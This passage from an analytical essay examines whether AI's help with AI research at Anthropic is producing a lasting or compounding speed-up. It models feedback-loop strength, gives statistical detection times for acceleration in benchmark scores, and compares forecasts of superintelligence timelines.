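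### A loop can double the rate and then stop

AI does not yet do all the research at any company, so today's feedback loop is weaker than the one in Forethought's model. The loop's strength, *G*, is the number of further doublings of software that one extra doubling leads to through AI's help with research. If *G* is 0.5, one extra doubling leads to half a doubling, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the first. If staff and computing power keep growing at their usual pace, the rate of progress therefore settles at 1/(1 − *G*) times what it would be without AI.

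| Loop strength *G* | Final rate, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A loop with half the necessary strength would thus produce a lasting doubling of the rate. The central estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, a ratio of 1.72, implies a *G* of about 0.4, and its rough interval of 1.3 to 2.5 implies 0.2 to 0.6. The true strength could be greater, because the rate may not have reached its final level and because larger training runs supply part of overall progress. If METR's estimate is right, it counts against a loop with only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, because such a loop could raise the rate by at most 25%.

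Other evidence suggests a weaker loop. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, but compute is only one of those inputs.

Keeping progress at twice its old rate requires AI's help to keep growing, because easy ideas run out sooner while the human workforce, as Cotra notes, grows at roughly its old pace. Suppose *r* is 1.4 and software efficiency doubles four times a year, up from twice. Research effort must then double 2.9 times a year instead of 1.4. If people and computing power supply the old growth, AI must multiply effective research effort by a further factor of 2.7 every year to maintain the new rate. If AI's help stopped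 growing, progress would gradually slow to its old pace.

A rising rate does not prove that *G* exceeds 1 either. In the same example, with *λ* = 1 and *G* = 0.5, the rate takes a little over two years to climb from half its final level to nine-tenths. During that time, the scores would curve upwards much as they would at the start of an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), written by two METR researchers and seven other economists, distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, as the run with *r* at 0.7 shows. The paper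 derives the condition from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) said it studies this question to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

### Testing the mechanism as well as the curve

In his 2015 working paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether computing was about to push the growth of the whole economy past a point after which it would keep accelerating. Because growth figures are noisy, he also worked out what else should be happening if such a point were near.

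His central question was how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as human labour. If it replaces them easily, businesses buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of total costs rises. Otherwise the share shrinks, and whatever computers cannot do holds back growth. Suppose computing makes up 10% of costs and its price halves relative to everything else. Its share rises to about 14% if the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, meaning that businesses switch readily, but falls to about 7% if the elasticity is 0.5.

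Nordhaus checked several signs of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of capital made up of information technology. Most of the tests were negative. Where the trends did point towards a singularity, extrapolating them put it many decades away.

Similar tests can be applied inside an AI company. One is whether AI's share of the work is rising, and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But the share would also rise in a loop with a *G* of 0.5, so this test is better at ruling out compounding than at confirming it. A flat share would have made a self-sustaining loop hard to believe.

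### Why compounding takes longer to see than a break

To test whether the new rate is itself rising, an analyst fits a curve to the scores since the break:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *qt*²

The slope at time *t* is *b* + 2*qt*, so the rate rises by 2*q* points a year every year. If the rate doubled once and then held steady, *q* is zero. A straight line can match the curve's level and average slope, which leaves only the bend to tell them apart. The variance of *q* is therefore about 180*σ*²/(*mT*⁵), where *σ* is the noise, *m* is the number of models a year and *T* is the number of years since the break. For a 5% test with 80% power, *z* is again 2.8, and the detection time is

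*T* = (180*z*²*σ*²/(*mq*²))^(1/5)

With noise of 2 points and six models a year, a single doubling of the rate from 14 to 28 points a year takes about 5 months to detect. A rate that rises by 28 points a year, every year (*q* = 14), takes about 16 months. That rise is extremely steep, since a developer that started at 14 points a year would be gaining 42 points a year one year later, and a slower rise would take longer to detect.

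| Yearly increase in the rate, points a year | Detection time |
|---|---|
| 28 | 16 months |
| 14 | 22 months |
| 7 | 29 months |

Better data help less here than they do in detecting a break. Halving the noise shortens the wait by 24%, compared with 37% for a break, and doubling the number of models shortens it by 13%, compared with 21%. An analyst who knows the old trend and the date of the break, and can rule out a step, waits 14 months instead of 16.

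A curve fitted to the whole record can show a steadily rising rate when the rate rose only once. Suppose progress runs at 14 points a year for two years and 28 points a year in the third. A quadratic curve fitted to all three years shows the rate rising by about 7 points a year every year, and that estimate is nearly five standard errors from zero. The success of accelerating curves in Epoch AI's comparison is therefore weak evidence that progress is still speeding up.

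Anthropic's recent record is too short for this test. If METR used the seven recent models assumed earlier, spread unevenly over twelve months and with noise of 2 points, the 95% interval for the yearly change in the rate would extend about 42 points a year either side of the estimate. The rate is only about 26 points a year, so we could not tell whether it was on course to more than double within a year or to fall to zero. Even if the rate were rising by 28 points a year, the increase would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

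The rise in the estimated slope ratio from 1.7 to 1.9 is not significant evidence of compounding if the 1.7 estimate came from the first four of those seven models. Adding the other three would typically change the ratio by 0.13 through noise alone, and the actual change of 0.2 is only about 1.5 times that.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 predict

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. She argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. The scores so far don't show whether the acceleration is compounding. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom 80,000 Hours quotes, gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

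The next table compares progress at a constant doubled rate with progress that keeps accelerating, so that each two years' worth takes half as long as the previous two years' worth. The table starts in October 2025 and uses Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year.

| Date | Points gained at a steady double rate | Points gained if each round takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14 | 11 |
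| October 2026 | 27 | 27 |
| February 2027 | 36 | 43 |
| April 2027 | 41 | 54 |
| July 2027 | 48 | 82 |

In the first year the two paths are never more than 2.3 points apart, which is about the size of the noise. They differ by 7 points by February 2027 and by almost 14 by April. The most alarming forecast is therefore the easiest to test, and results from two or three new models could be strong evidence against it. If the rate rose by 7 points a year every year, the increase would not be detectable until early 2028. A deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would make the results harder to interpret, because the curve would flatten regardless of the returns to research.

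METR saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the study and that it has no confidence in this conclusion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose post ETV Bharat reproduces, notes that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. A bottleneck would weaken the loop, so not finding one leaves compounding possible. It does not show that *r* or *G* is above 1, because ideas can get harder to find without any obvious obstacle.

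Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google concerns a different part of the loop, AI's usefulness on real research tasks. Benchmark gains feed back into research only to the extent that AI also becomes more useful on those tasks. If the tasks that agents can reliably finish at OpenAI are lengthening much more slowly than expected from benchmark trends, *G* is lower than the scores imply. Naam's four months of data are too short to establish that. Anthropic's staff polls suggest the opposite, with reported productivity doubling in a few months, but METR considers them very weak evidence.

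Scores alone cannot show that an acceleration is self-sustaining, however long the record, because Anthropic keeps adding staff and computing power. A clear upward curve in its scores could come from a loop with a *G* above 1, from a weaker loop still approaching its final rate, or from faster growth in those inputs. To tell these causes apart, analysts would need the company's figures for research staff, experiments and computing power over the same months as the scores.
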